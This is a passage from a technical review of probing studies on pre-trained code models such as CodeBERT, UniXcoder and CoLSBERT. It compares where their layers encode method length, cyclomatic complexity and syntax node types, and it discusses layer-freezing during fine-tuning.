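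A comparison with 2021 shows how much these scores depend on the sample. All four models from the first study scored lower on complexity in 2023, CodeBERT by 2 points and the others by 8 to 12. The absence of getters and setters probably explains part of the drop, because they are the easiest methods without decisions to recognize. GraphCodeBERT went from 5 points ahead of CodeBERT to 3 points behind. All four models improved on length, but BERT, the best of them in 2021, ranked seventh of the nine models. Its earlier lead did not hold with a new sample of methods and retuned probes, so it is poor evidence about tokenizers or about how training on code affects information about length.

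Npath complexity is the one measure of control flow that is new here. It counts the possible routes through a method, leaving out repeated trips around a loop. For `f` there are three: skip the loop, enter it and fail the `if`, or enter it and pass. That happens to equal the cyclomatic complexity, but the two measures soon diverge. With k `if` statements in a row,

cyclomatic complexity = k + 1, Npath complexity = 2ᵏ

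because each new `if` adds one independent path but doubles the number of routes. Five such statements give 6 and 32. To cover this range, Karmakar and Robbes sorted the values into ten bins that widen from a single value to 31–100. They expected Npath complexity to be harder to predict than cyclomatic complexity, and the best score is indeed 4 points lower. But CodeBERTa, CodeReviewer, CodeT5 and UniXcoder all did slightly better on it, perhaps because one of those wide bins can cover methods that cyclomatic complexity would put in different classes.

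### Zero, few and many

The pattern of errors is more informative than the accuracy. On the counting and complexity tasks, Karmakar and Robbes found that the probes recognized class 0 much better than any other. Among the other classes, they tended to overpredict one low label and one high label. The probes could distinguish methods with no branches from methods with some, and to a degree few from many, but could not determine the exact number.

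A probe that sorted methods perfectly into none, few and many, but could make no finer distinction, would score 30% on ten equal classes. If it always answered 0 for the first group, 2 for the second and 7 for the third, it would get those three classes right and the other seven wrong. Six of the nine models scored between 25% and 31% on cyclomatic complexity, and a probe would need only a moderately finer scale to match the best model's 39.5%.

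The same three-way probe would score 60% on a task with five classes. Indentation depth has five classes, and BERT (59.5%) and CodeBERT (64.7%) score close to that. So the models may represent indentation depth about as coarsely as cyclomatic complexity, and much of the 25-point difference between the best scores on the two tasks may come from the number of classes. Correcting for chance doesn't remove this effect, since the probe would still cover 50% of the distance from chance to a perfect score with five classes but only 22% with ten.

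Karmakar and Robbes also tried predicting the metrics as numbers, which would have given credit for near misses, and found the same patterns across layers. They chose to predict exact classes instead, partly so that a probe could not score well by giving every long method a high value.

The coarse scale may come from a rough count of the branching keywords in a method, which would also explain the results on the task of counting control structures. In that task, the probe predicts how many `if`, `for`, `while`, `do`, `switch` and `try` blocks a method contains, regardless of how they fit together. The best score is 39.5%, the same as for cyclomatic complexity. The nine models also rank in almost the same order on the two tasks, and the profiles peak in the same part of the network. If the models represented the paths through a method, one would expect their results on the two tasks to differ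 somewhere.

Indentation depth is harder to infer from keywords. Without tabs and line breaks, a model has to infer it largely from opening and closing braces. An experiment by Troshin and Chirkova indicates that code models rely on punctuation. When they replaced all the punctuation in their Java methods with a placeholder, PLBART's results fell to about BERT's level or below on nearly every task. Replacing the keywords made little difference. Their tasks included syntax-tree depth, which is close to indentation depth, but not cyclomatic complexity, where keywords should matter more.

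### Layer profiles by task

Karmakar and Robbes summarized the profiles by ranking. For each task they ranked the layers within each model, from worst to best, and averaged the ranks over the models with 12 layers:

R(l) = (1/M) Σ rₘ(l)

where rₘ(l) is the rank of layer l in model m and M the number of models. CodeBERTa and PLBART, which have six layers, do not enter these averages.

By this measure, keyword tagging peaks clearly at layer 1. Length has a broad peak in the first half of the network and falls off in the last layers, as does the task on misspelled types. Cyclomatic complexity, Npath complexity and the number of control structures peak in the early-middle layers. Indentation depth and the number of variables peak in the middle layers. Three of the tasks on faulty code rise almost continuously to the end. The last layer often does better than the few before it, so some profiles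 have a second, smaller peak there.

The early peak for keywords makes sense because the task is about words. If the model's starting vectors already place `float` near `int`, each further layer mixes in more of the surrounding code and makes the resemblance harder to recover. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that many clusters of hidden states in the early layers form around shared lexical properties, and *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports the highest accuracy for syntax-tree nodes in the earliest layers of two much larger models. The routes through the syntax tree show a different pattern. Troshin and Chirkova found that the middle layers were usually best for their syntactic tasks. A token's identity seems to be available from the start, but its place in the program seems to take several layers of attention to compute, so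 studies that treat both as syntax will disagree about which layers encode it.

The order broadly matches the English results of Jawahar and colleagues, with length early, structure in the middle, and the tasks that most require judging whether code makes sense toward the end. Cyclomatic complexity comes slightly later than the type of a single token, as the analogy with long-distance agreement suggested, but earlier than indentation depth, the simplest of the study's three measures of complexity. Karmakar and Robbes warn against reading too much into the pattern, because several tasks don't fit it. Troshin and Chirkova's "middle" runs from layer 4 to layer 10, more than half of a 12-layer network, so it is not surprising that their results agree with INSPECT's on structural tasks.

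Averaging ranks keeps one erratic model from dominating the result, but it discards the size of the differences. Suppose three layers of one model score 39.0, 39.1 and 39.2%, and the same layers of another score 20, 30 and 40%. Both models get the ranks 1, 2 and 3, although the first model's ranks would be mostly due to chance, because differences of a tenth of a point are well within the sampling error. A peak in the averaged profile therefore shows that models tend to agree on which layers are better, but not that choosing one of those layers would noticeably help a tool builder. Heatmaps in the paper's appendix give the accuracies from which the ranks were computed.

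Averages can also hide differences between models. If the ranks rose steadily from layer 1 to layer 12 in half the models and fell steadily in the other half, every layer would have an average rank of 6.5, and the average profile would be flat even though no individual model's profile was. The early-middle peak for cyclomatic complexity is also an average across models, so a particular model may not follow it.

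### Layer profiles by model

The models do differ a good deal. Karmakar and Robbes made a second set of profiles by averaging each model's ranks over all fifteen tasks:

| Model | Where its layers rank highest |
|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | middle, very clearly; layer 10 is nearly always among the worst |
| JavaBERT | middle |
| CodeBERT, CodeT5 | middle, less clearly |
| PLBART | second half, but nearer the middle than the end |
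| BERT | rises to the next-to-last layer, then drops |
| CodeReviewer, CodeBERTa | rise to the last layer |
| UniXcoder | separate peaks at layers 2, 8 and 12, with layer 8 the best |

BERT's rising profile and its nearly flat curves on code in the 2021 study can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. A tiny but steady improvement across layers looks flat in percentages, but in ranks it becomes a full climb from worst to best. If that explains the difference, BERT's later layers are only slightly better than its early ones, and the flatness that reassured Karmakar and Robbes in 2021 remains.

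CodeBERTa peaks at a similar layer number to CodeBERT, but this is later in relative depth because CodeBERTa has only six layers. CodeReviewer has the full 12 layers, so a smaller layer count cannot explain its late profile. The model's general design alone cannot explain it either, because CodeT5 has the same general design and peaks in the middle.

UniXcoder's profile is the hardest to explain. Each layer adds its output to its input, so one would expect neighboring layers to score alike, but three layers score much better than their neighbors. Sampling error can produce isolated peaks on a single task, but it is less likely to produce them at the same three layers in an average over fifteen. The summary token may be part of the reason. UniXcoder learned to represent whole fragments by averaging all its tokens in the last layer, and this training did not require the summary token's vector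 to become steadily more informative from layer to layer.

### Training objective, size and design

Karmakar and Robbes regard the training objective as one of the most important influences on the scores. PLBART, JavaBERT and CodeBERTa, the models that did worse than BERT overall, were all trained only with objectives designed for natural language. GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5, UniXcoder and CodeReviewer each had at least one objective designed for code. CodeBERT is the exception, since its task of detecting replaced tokens came from work on English, but Karmakar and Robbes argue that learning to tell real code from plausible fakes in effect teaches the model about code.

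That answer may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because one could also say that restoring hidden tokens in Java teaches a model about code. The models also don't divide neatly into better and worse. CodeReviewer scores below BERT on nine of the fifteen tasks and UniXcoder on six, the same number as CodeBERTa, which is supposedly in the weaker group. On cyclomatic complexity, GraphCodeBERT is the only one of the four models with objectives made for code that beats BERT, and CodeBERT beats all four. UniXcoder scored 28.1% on this task despite its training on flattened syntax trees.

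The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a training objective helps with properties that resemble it. GraphCodeBERT learned to follow the flow of data between variables, and it is the best model at counting them. CodeReviewer was trained on diffs, which consist of short runs of changed lines, and it leads on keywords and length but does badly on tasks about whole methods. Troshin and Chirkova similarly found that GraphCodeBERT was best at predicting data-flow edges, which is nearly its training task, and that it and CodeT5 did best on tasks about the use of variables. No model in INSPECT had an objective that resembled computing cyclomatic complexity, which may be why no model's training made much difference on that task. Specializing can also make a model worse at other tasks, since among the code models only JavaBERT is worse than GraphCodeBERT at tagging keywords.

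CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT also can't be treated as two independent successes. Troshin and Chirkova describe GraphCodeBERT as an extension of CodeBERT, and the two score nearly the same on most of the faulty-code tasks, including swapped tokens, where every other model is close to chance. What the two models have in common might matter more than their different objectives.

INSPECT shows no clear relationship between model size and probe performance. The two best models are of middling size, the largest does well only on some tasks, and PLBART is larger than CodeBERT but the worst of all on cyclomatic complexity. PLBART and CodeBERTa, two of the three weakest models, also have half as many layers as the rest, and the study cannot separate the effect of depth from that of parameter count or training data. Troshin and Chirkova tested size more directly by comparing a small and a larger version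 of both CodeT5 and PLBART. The larger versions did better on three tasks about variables, while most other results were about equal. On routes through the syntax tree, the error rate was 1.2% for the small CodeT5 and 1.3% for the larger one, which left little room for improvement. The largest model in that comparison had 400 million parameters, far fewer than current code models, and neither study can show how results change at larger sizes.

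Training on a single language did not visibly help either: JavaBERT and the Java version of PLBART were among the weakest models on these Java-only tasks. Karmakar and Robbes note that a proper test would compare a Java-only GraphCodeBERT with the multilingual one.

Model architecture may have affected the length scores. The three best models on that task, CodeReviewer, PLBART and CodeT5, are all encoder-decoders, while the encoders score close to BERT or below it. UniXcoder can work as either, and when used as an encoder it scored like the other encoders. The difference might instead come from the choice of summary token. If that token was at the end of the input, as is conventional in models like PLBART, its position would give the length directly.

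The summary token may also have lowered some models' scores on other tasks. In INSPECT, probes for a replaced identifier scored 50.5% on PLBART, which is chance level, and 62.2% on CodeT5. On a very similar task, Troshin and Chirkova's probes reached 92% on PLBART and 95% on CodeT5. Karmakar and Robbes attribute the difference to their version of the task being better at distinguishing models. But Troshin and Chirkova gave their probe the hidden states of the suspect identifier, while the INSPECT probe had to detect a fault anywhere in the method from one summary vector. PLBART's hidden states evidently contain the information at the position of the fault, but it doesn't reach the summary token in a usable form. The same could be true of control flow, so a low cyclomatic complexity score for PLBART, CodeT5 or UniXcoder may reflect the choice of vector as much as what the model encodes about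 code. This weakens any ranking of training objectives based on those scores.

### The missing decoder-only models

INSPECT contains no decoder-only models. Karmakar and Robbes tried two, CodeGPT and CodeGen, but left them out because they scored very badly and the researchers suspected a cause other than a lack of knowledge. They suggest that decoders may work differently from encoders and be harder to probe, or that these models, having learned from a continuous stream of files, may not clearly represent where a function begins and ends. They could not probe Codex, also decoder-only and one of the most successful code models of the time, because they had no access to its weights.

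Leaving out results because they look wrong is understandable in a comparison meant to be fair to each model. But the method gives very low scores to models that can write working programs. That limitation is worth documenting, and readers can't see it in the published averages. The omission also means that every INSPECT profile describes a network that processes code in both directions.

Troshin and Chirkova's approach suggests that the problem with probing decoders could be overcome. They included a version of CodeGPT among their models. For local tasks they used the hidden states of the relevant tokens, and for tasks about a whole fragment they averaged over all tokens. All their code models beat the simple baselines, but CodeGPT fell clearly behind on detecting misused variables, where the decisive evidence can come after the variable and a left-to-right model has not yet seen it. In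 encoder-decoder models, the decoder was usually as good as the encoder or somewhat worse. For CodeT5, the error on routes through the syntax tree rose from 1.3% in the encoder to 3.6% in the decoder, and the error on misused variables rose from 4.6% to 17.6%. These losses are real but much less severe than the failure that led Karmakar and Robbes to set their decoders aside.

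## A conflicting result, 2023: cyclomatic complexity in the last layers of UniXcoder

In July 2023, five months before INSPECT appeared, Shi and colleagues presented probes of UniXcoder at ISSTA, a software testing conference. Their probe predicted cyclomatic complexity with 89.8% accuracy and relied mostly on the last layers. Karmakar and Robbes got 28.1% accuracy from the same model and at most 39.5% from any model, and they found complexity easiest to recover in the early-middle layers.

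Shi and colleagues were mainly interested in the time taken by fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pre-trained model to one job. They report that fine-tuning CodeT5 on a single code generation dataset takes over 40 hours. If some layers hardly change during fine-tuning, developers could save time by not updating them. Shi and colleagues used the probes to examine what each layer contributes before and after fine-tuning.

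### Four tasks modelled on a compiler

A compiler first splits code into tokens, then builds a syntax tree, then analyses the program further. The four probing tasks roughly follow that order:

- Token type: the probe sorts each token into one of five types (identifier, keyword, operator, number or string).
- Tree matching: the probe decides whether a given syntax tree belongs to a given function. Shared names would make this trivial, so the researchers deleted the source text from the leaves and kept only the node types. For the false pairs, they took the tree of a different function.
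- Meaning: a linear map tries to bring together programs that solve the same problem. The programs come from POJ-104, a collection of 104 problems with 500 solutions each in C and C++.
- Cyclomatic complexity: the probe predicts McCabe's M for the whole function.

None of these is AST node tagging. Token types require even less context than node tagging. Tree matching concerns the whole tree, but a wrong tree will often have the wrong size too, so a probe could reject some pairs by size alone.

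The code for every task except the one on meaning came from the Python part of CodeSearchNet. Shi and colleagues cut functions off at 512 tokens and averaged each result over three random seeds. They also probed GraphCodeBERT, but the figures in the paper are for UniXcoder. They report that the conclusions generally hold for both models.

### One probe on a weighted sum of layers

INSPECT trains a separate probe on every layer. Shi and colleagues instead trained one probe per task on a mixture of all layers:

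F = Σ λₗHˡ, with λₗ = exp(aₗ) / Σ exp(aₖ)

Hˡ stands for the hidden states at layer l, and aₗ is a single number for that layer, trained together with the probe's parameters, W and b. The second formula is a softmax, so the weights λₗ are positive and sum to 1. Researchers take λₗ as the contribution of layer l. As printed, the softmax includes layer 0 but the sum omits it, probably by mistake. The omission matters most for token types, since a token's starting vector already identifies the token. The technique comes from ELMo, an earlier language model, and Tenney and colleagues had already used it on BERT.

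Separate probes produce twelve accuracies, each measured on functions outside the training set, while layer weighting produces one accuracy for the whole network and a set of weights. As *What's so special about BERT's layers?* points out, these weights are learned from the training data alone, so they don't show how important a layer is for unseen data. Training a single-layer probe is a convex problem, but layer weighting multiplies two unknowns, λₗ and W, which makes the problem non-convex. Training can therefore settle on different weights from different starting points.

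These are the scores in percent. The score for meaning is mean average precision, which measures how high the other solutions to the same problem rank in a search. The other scores are accuracies.

| Task | Random | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned for code search | Layers with significantly larger weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token type | 76.14 | 99.98 | 99.95 | 1, 2 and 4 |
| Tree matching | 64.70 | 95.60 | 95.10 | 4 to 7 |
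| Meaning | 46.10 | 73.25 | 71.55 | none |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 34.80 | 89.80 | 62.20 | last |

Shi and colleagues concluded that UniXcoder captures lexical properties in the lower layers, syntax in the middle layers, structure (meaning control flow) in the higher layers, and meaning across the whole model. The lexical and syntactic results fit the other evidence fairly well, since INSPECT also found keywords easiest to classify in the lowest layers and most structural properties somewhere in the middle. The exception is complexity, which is also the task on which the pre-trained vectors improve most over the random ones, by 55 points compared with 24 to 31 on the other tasks.

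### Labels, vectors and languages

The two studies used different labels for complexity. INSPECT used ten classes of equal size. Shi and colleagues do not give the number or sizes of their classes in the paper, but the random baseline narrows the possibilities.

The random vectors behind that baseline must have reflected the input, as the vectors of a network with untrained weights do. They scored 46.1% on POJ-104, where a random ordering of the programs would have a mean average precision of about 1%, or about 10% if the test covered only ten of the problems. For complexity, such vectors could provide clues about a function's length or its keywords. Even without any clues, a probe can use its offsets b to give the most common answer every time. The most common class therefore cannot make up much more than 34.8% of the data, so there must be at least three classes.

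If Shi and colleagues used exactly three classes, their accuracy might barely conflict with INSPECT's. The probes in INSPECT seemed to distinguish little more than no branches, a few and many, which gives only 30% accuracy on ten classes but would give 100% on a task with just those three. If Shi and colleagues instead used exact complexity values and left functions in their natural proportions, simple functions would be more common than in INSPECT. That would also help the probe, but it would still have to count branches quite accurately to reach 89.8%. Their replication package contains the datasets, so counting the labels would show which they used.

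The input vector may also matter. The weighted sum still has one vector per token, and Shi and colleagues do not specify how they reduced these to one for complexity. They probably averaged over tokens, as they did when comparing layers before and after fine-tuning. Karmakar and Robbes used the summary token. An average includes every `if` and `for` in the function, whether or not attention has carried that information to the summary token. But it reflects the proportion of branching keywords more directly than their number, and a linear probe cannot multiply that proportion by the function's length to get the number.

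Averaging might also explain why complexity appears in the last layers. UniXcoder is trained to match two encodings of the same fragment, each of which is the average of the last layer's vectors. Any detail that helps to distinguish fragments is useful for this, including the amount of branching. GraphCodeBERT has no such objective, so if its weights for complexity are just as concentrated in the last layers, UniXcoder's objective cannot be the main reason. GraphCodeBERT's results are in the online appendix to Shi and colleagues' paper.

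The programming language seems a weaker explanation. UniXcoder was trained on both Python and Java, which use mostly the same keywords for branches and loops. Python marks blocks by indentation instead of braces, which could make nesting easier or harder to recover, but cyclomatic complexity does not depend on nesting. Neither study varied the language alone, so it could still have an effect. A proper test would use the same labels and the same kind of vector for both languages. The public INSPECT datasets could supply the Java methods.

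A later result makes it unlikely that the gap comes from a peculiarity of INSPECT's software. *Scaling Laws Behind Code Understanding Model* (2024) reports 34.73% for a UniXcoder fine-tuned for code search and probed on the balanced Java data from 2021, using only the last layer. Shi and colleagues got 62.2% after the same kind of fine-tuning. If complexity is mainly in the last layers, as they claim, probing only the last layer should have lowered the score only slightly. This again suggests that the gap comes from the labels or the vectors.

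### Why the largest weight can be on the wrong layer

The results differ less on location than on accuracy. INSPECT's early-middle peak is an average over models, and UniXcoder's own score for complexity could be high at layer 12, one of its best layers overall. But layer weighting could favor the last layer even if every layer did equally well.

Consider an invented model with two layers and only one number per layer. Both numbers estimate how many branches a function has, with errors of the same typical size that are independent of each other. The only other difference is that the first layer stores its estimate multiplied by ten. For a function with three branches, the values might be:

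| Invented example | Estimate | Stored value | Best weight | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1/11 | 2.91 |
| Layer 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 10/11 | 2.55 |

Separate probes would do equally well on the two layers, because a linear probe can divide by ten. A probe on the weighted sum can do better than either, because averaging the two estimates partly cancels their errors. To give both estimates equal influence, it has to weight layer 2 ten times as heavily as layer 1. The weighted values add up to 5.45, which the probe's own parameters can rescale to 3.0. Someone who looked only at the weights would wrongly conclude that layer 2 held 91% of the information about branches.

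*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) describes a real case in XLNet, an English language model whose vectors are much shorter at the embedding layer than at later layers. Other researchers had found a large weight on the embedding layer and concluded that XLNet relied heavily on it to work out which expressions refer to the same thing. Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the weight may only compensate for the short vectors. They also warn that even the small differences in vector length between BERT's layers could affect the weights. Two remedies are to rescale all vectors to the same length before mixing them or to probe each layer separately. Shi and colleagues mention neither rescaling nor the lengths of UniXcoder's vectors.

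Mixture weights can exaggerate a small difference between layers even when their scales match. Suppose the invented layers used the same scale for their estimates, and layer 1 had the same error as layer 2 plus a little extra. Adding layer 1 to the mixture could only make the estimate worse, so the best probe would give layer 2 all the weight, even though separate probes on the two layers might differ by a single percentage point.

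Something similar seems to happen in BERT. Tenney and colleagues compared the weights with cumulative scoring, which trains a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. In the 24-layer version of BERT, the largest gains in score for many tasks came in layers 1 to 7, but the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The highest weights tended to be at or just after the last layer that improved the score. By analogy, UniXcoder's large weight at the end may mean that the last layers help with a few difficult functions, while earlier layers are enough for most.

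The weights can carry some information about which layers matter. *Shared Doubt* (2026) examined probes that estimate how confident a language model should be in its answers. In Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model, altering a layer tended to have a larger effect if that layer had a larger weight. Yet a probe with fixed, equal weights did about as well as one with learned weights, and the learned weights varied more between random seeds than between the languages of the training data. Shi and colleagues used three seeds, and their significance test supports the claim that the last layers get more weight. The test does not measure how much accuracy the probe would lose without those layers.

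### How fine-tuning for code search affects complexity

Fine-tuning gives evidence about where UniXcoder encodes these properties that depends less on the weights. In code search, a model finds the function that matches an English description. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned UniXcoder for this task on matching pairs, then repeated the four probes. The scores for token type, tree matching and meaning each fell by less than 2 points, while the score for complexity fell by 27.6.

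Shi and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning changed each layer. For 5,000 code fragments, they averaged the hidden states at each layer and computed the cosine similarity between every two fragments. They then correlated the similarities from before and after fine-tuning. A correlation of 1 would mean that fine-tuning had left the relations between fragments intact. Across code search and four other tasks, the correlation was at least 0.95 for the bottom five layers, at least 0.9 for the bottom seven and above 0.8 for the bottom nine. At the top layer it was 0.5 or lower, except for code completion. They suggest that fine-tuning for completion changes the top layer less because UniXcoder already used that layer to predict tokens in pre-training.

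If the first nine layers had been enough to predict complexity with about 90% accuracy, a probe with access to all the layers should have kept most of its accuracy by shifting its weight to those nine, since they changed little. It did not keep most of its accuracy, which suggests that part of the information it needed was in the last three layers. This is better evidence that complexity is encoded late than the probe's weights are.

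This evidence is still indirect, because the correlation summarizes all the differences between fragments and can stay high even if one minor direction, such as the one for complexity, changes a great deal. The weights after fine-tuning are also puzzling, because the last layers still had the largest weights for complexity, although they had changed most and the score had fallen so far. In English, Fayyaz and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually moved the center of the information to earlier layers, because the final layers lost some of it. Perhaps UniXcoder's earlier layers had little information about complexity to add. Or perhaps the joint training of weights and probe reached a poor solution, in which case more information about complexity survived than the 62.2% indicates.

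Cumulative scoring could distinguish these cases. If a probe on the first nine layers of the pre-trained model scored close to 90%, the claim about the last layers would be wrong. A score around 60% would support the claim and mean that the earlier layers hold a rough estimate which the last layers refine. The labels and the choice of vector probably explain most of the gap in accuracy between the two studies. It is still unclear where UniXcoder represents complexity best.

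Shi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning reduced the score because code search depends more on the words, syntax and meaning of code than on its control flow. This is plausible, since a description such as "return the largest value" fits a function with a loop and an `if` as well as one that calls a library function. Fine-tuning should bring both functions close to the description, and the difference in their complexity hinders this. The researchers also considered vanishing gradients, in which the training signal fades before it reaches the lower layers, but thought the problem had little effect because adding each layer's input to its output gives the signal a direct path down.

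### Freezing the lower layers

The similarity results led Shi and colleagues to a method they call Telly-K, which freezes the token embeddings and the bottom K layers during fine-tuning. The frozen layers still process every input, but training no longer has to compute or apply updates for them. They tried every K from 0 to 11. For code search in Python, some of the results were:

| Frozen parts | Trained parameters (millions) | Training time | Search score |
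|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125.9 | 2 h 35 min | 0.720 |
| Embeddings | 85.0 | 2 h 7 min | 0.727 |
| Embeddings and layers 1–5 | 49.6 | 35 min | 0.726 |
| Embeddings and layers 1–7 | 35.4 | 30 min | 0.725 |
| Embeddings and layers 1–9 | 21.3 | 25 min | 0.718 |
| Embeddings and layers 1–10 | 14.2 | 22 min | 0.710 |
| Embeddings and layers 1–11 | 7.1 | 19 min | 0.694 |

The search score is the mean reciprocal rank. A query counts 1 if the right function comes first in the results, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. With nine layers frozen, fine-tuning updates only 17% of the parameters, and the score falls by 0.002. With eleven frozen, only the last layer can adapt, and the score is still 0.694. Code search does require fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues report that without it, CodeBERT scores 0.001 and GraphCodeBERT 0.156.

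Freezing nine layers cuts the time for one pass through the training data from about 17 minutes to 8. Training also stops earlier, as the total times correspond to nine passes for the full model and three with nine layers frozen. The number of passes depends on when the validation score stops improving, and it drops from eight to three between K = 2 and K = 3, so the reduction in passes may be less dependable than the reduction in time per pass.

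Several of the partly frozen models score slightly higher than the fully fine-tuned one. Shi and colleagues suggest that training fewer parameters reduces overfitting, but they say this needs further study. With the roughly 1,000 Python test examples they list, the standard error of the search score would be about 0.01, so a gain of 0.007 is weak evidence of improvement.

How many layers one can freeze depends on the task. In clone detection, which involves identifying pieces of code that do the same thing, freezing eleven layers lowered the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) only from 0.95 to 0.94. In code generation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference solution, fell from 33.8 to 31.3 with nine layers frozen and to 27.7 with eleven. Shi and colleagues recommend freezing seven layers as a general compromise.

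This advice is based on the search scores and the finding that the lower layers change little, not on where complexity is located. Full fine-tuning produced a good search model while making complexity much harder to recover, so a layer's score on complexity is a poor guide to whether to train that layer for code search.

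## The 2021 probes applied to adapters, fine-tuned models and a larger encoder

Shi and colleagues built their own datasets, so it is hard to tell why their results differ from those of Karmakar and Robbes. Two other groups reused the 2021 Java datasets for length, node types and complexity. Their work is the closest to a replication of the first study, although neither group set out to replicate it. One group inserted small trainable modules into frozen models, and the other fine-tuned the models and added a much larger one.

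### Adapters in frozen models

An adapter is a small network that developers insert into each layer of a trained model. They then train only the adapters and leave the model's own weights frozen. Saberi, Fard and Chen (2023), in *Utilization of Pre-trained Language Models for Adapter-based Knowledge Transfer in Software Engineering*, wanted to know whether adapters could teach code to RoBERTa, the English encoder whose architecture CodeBERT shares. Their adapters compute

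A(h, r) = U · ReLU(D · h) + r

where r is the output of the layer's feed-forward network and h the normalized hidden state. The matrix D shrinks h from 768 numbers to fewer (apparently 384, judging by the parameter count), ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and U expands the result to 768 numbers again. A full set of these adapters has 7.4 million parameters, against 123 million in RoBERTa. Training one took 35 hours on a single graphics card, whereas CodeBERT's pre-training took 384 hours on 16 of them.

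Saberi and colleagues trained the adapters to restore hidden tokens in code, one programming language at a time. They then probed RoBERTa, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT at every layer, with and without adapters. They published the results as curves, so only the trends are available.

Comparing RoBERTa with and without adapters is cleaner than the 2021 study's comparison of BERT and CodeBERT. BERT and CodeBERT differ in their tokenizers, training texts and objectives, any of which could explain a gap between them. The two versions of RoBERTa share a tokenizer and original weights, so a gap between them must come from the adapters and their training on code.

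Length was easiest to recover in the lower layers, around the fourth. Plain RoBERTa consistently beat both code models, as BERT had done in 2021. BERT's lead could have come from its tokenizer, but RoBERTa and CodeBERT share a tokenizer, so something else must explain the difference between them. With adapters, RoBERTa fell to about the level of the code models, except at layer 4, where it had the highest score. Adapters also lowered CodeBERT's scores in most layers. On these methods, training on code seems to make length harder to recover. Saberi and colleagues suggest that an English model does well because counting tokens requires no knowledge of code, but that would better explain RoBERTa matching the code models than beating them. The effect may also be specific to this dataset, since BERT lost its lead on the new methods in INSPECT.

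RoBERTa with adapters scored below the code models on node types in layers 3 to 5, caught up from layer 6 and passed GraphCodeBERT in layers 10 to 12. The gap may have closed because a vector at layer 6 has gone through twice as many adapters as one at layer 3. GraphCodeBERT had the lowest score of the four models on this task in 2021, so passing it is a modest result.

On complexity, RoBERTa with adapters did about as well as the two code models without them. Saberi and colleagues take the similar trends on all three tasks as a strong sign that the adapted model understands the structure of code. The complexity result is weak evidence for this, because BERT scored slightly above CodeBERT on the same data in 2021 without any training on code. The relevant comparison is with plain RoBERTa, and their discussion mentions no gain over it on this task.

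In another experiment from the same paper, adapters raised RoBERTa's accuracy at restoring hidden Java tokens from 50.8% to 75.6%, level with a version of CodeBERT trained only on that objective (75.5%). In a harder test, the hidden word was always `max` or `min`, so choosing correctly required inferring the function's purpose. Adapters raised RoBERTa's accuracy on this test only from 59.8% to 66.8%, while CodeBERT reached 91.1%. The three probes do not reveal this difference, since RoBERTa with adapters scores about the same on them as CodeBERT.

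Adapters made the three properties slightly harder to recover from models already trained on code. Saberi and colleagues had expected this, because an adapter trained on one programming language can interfere with what a model has learned from six. An adapter could have left the model unchanged, since it outputs r when U contains only zeros. The changes made in training must therefore have helped the model restore hidden tokens, even though they made the properties harder to recover.

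### CoLSBERT and the last layer

*Scaling Laws Behind Code Understanding Model* asks whether encoders for code improve with size, as generative models do. Its researchers trained encoders with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters on the same data. The error in restoring hidden tokens fell roughly as a power law,

e = k · x^(−α)

where x is the number of parameters and k and α are constants. The gains slowed above 354 million parameters, perhaps because 1.8 million functions were too few for the larger models.

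They then trained CoLSBERT, an encoder with 1.5 billion parameters, on far more data, 351 billion tokens of code in six languages. It has 32 layers and vectors of 1,920 numbers, and its only training objective was to restore hidden tokens. After fine-tuning, it beat CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder at both code search and clone detection.

To find out why, the researchers probed the last layer of the fine-tuned models. The table gives their accuracies in percent, with the 2021 scores of the frozen models for comparison:

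| Model | Fine-tuned for | Length | Node types | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | | 20.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| CodeBERT | nothing (2021) | 68.2 | 89.5 | 41.4 |
| CodeBERT | code search | 39.8 | 87.1 | 29.0 |
| CodeBERT | clone detection | 54.5 | 90.3 | 35.8 |
| GraphCodeBERT | nothing (2021) | 71.1 | 85.5 | 46.7 |
| GraphCodeBERT | code search | 43.4 | 53.5 | 31.7 |
| GraphCodeBERT | clone detection | 46.6 | 74.1 | 35.0 |
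| UniXcoder | code search | 49.9 | 10.2 | 34.7 |
| UniXcoder | clone detection | 56.4 | 10.9 | 37.1 |
| CoLSBERT | code search | 61.2 | 88.1 | 34.4 |
| CoLSBERT | clone detection | 70.5 | 85.9 | 40.5 |

CodeBERT scored 28 points lower on length and 12 points lower on complexity when probed after fine-tuning on code search than it did in the 2021 study. The table doesn't show whether fine-tuning made this information harder to recover or the last layer was already poor at these tasks. The second explanation is possible if the 2021 scores come from each model's best layer, as INSPECT's do.

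The paper's appendix plots accuracy at every layer of the fine-tuned models and shows that the last layer can be unrepresentative. In CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, accuracy rises and then falls on every task. UniXcoder's accuracy on length and complexity falls and later recovers. CoLSBERT's accuracy on length falls layer by layer, so the 61.2% in the table comes from the low end of its curve. Its accuracy on complexity rises and then falls, and on node types it stays high throughout. Ranking these models by their last layers therefore compares some models near their lowest accuracy with another that has partly recovered.

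All four models also scored higher on length and complexity after fine-tuning for clone detection than for code search. Clone detection teaches a model to represent a function similarly to other solutions to the same problem, which may well resemble it in length and branching, whereas the English descriptions in code search rarely indicate either. Clone detection also has a smaller training set (32,000 programs, compared with 251,000 functions in Python alone for code search), so fine-tuning may have changed the models less.

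*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* gives separate evidence that UniXcoder's last layer changes with the fine-tuning task. The study grouped that layer's hidden states into 350 clusters. In the pre-trained model, 9% of the clusters consisted mostly of tokens with the same ending. That share rose to 19% after fine-tuning to identify programming languages and to 30% after fine-tuning to detect compile errors.

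### UniXcoder's collapse on node types

The strangest result in the table is UniXcoder's score of about 10% on node types, because the model's training input included syntax trees. Guo and colleagues added 1,416 special tokens to its vocabulary to represent the inner nodes of those trees. The appendix on CoLSBERT reports that UniXcoder's accuracy dropped sharply at layer 3 and suggests that its other pre-training objectives may have done harm.

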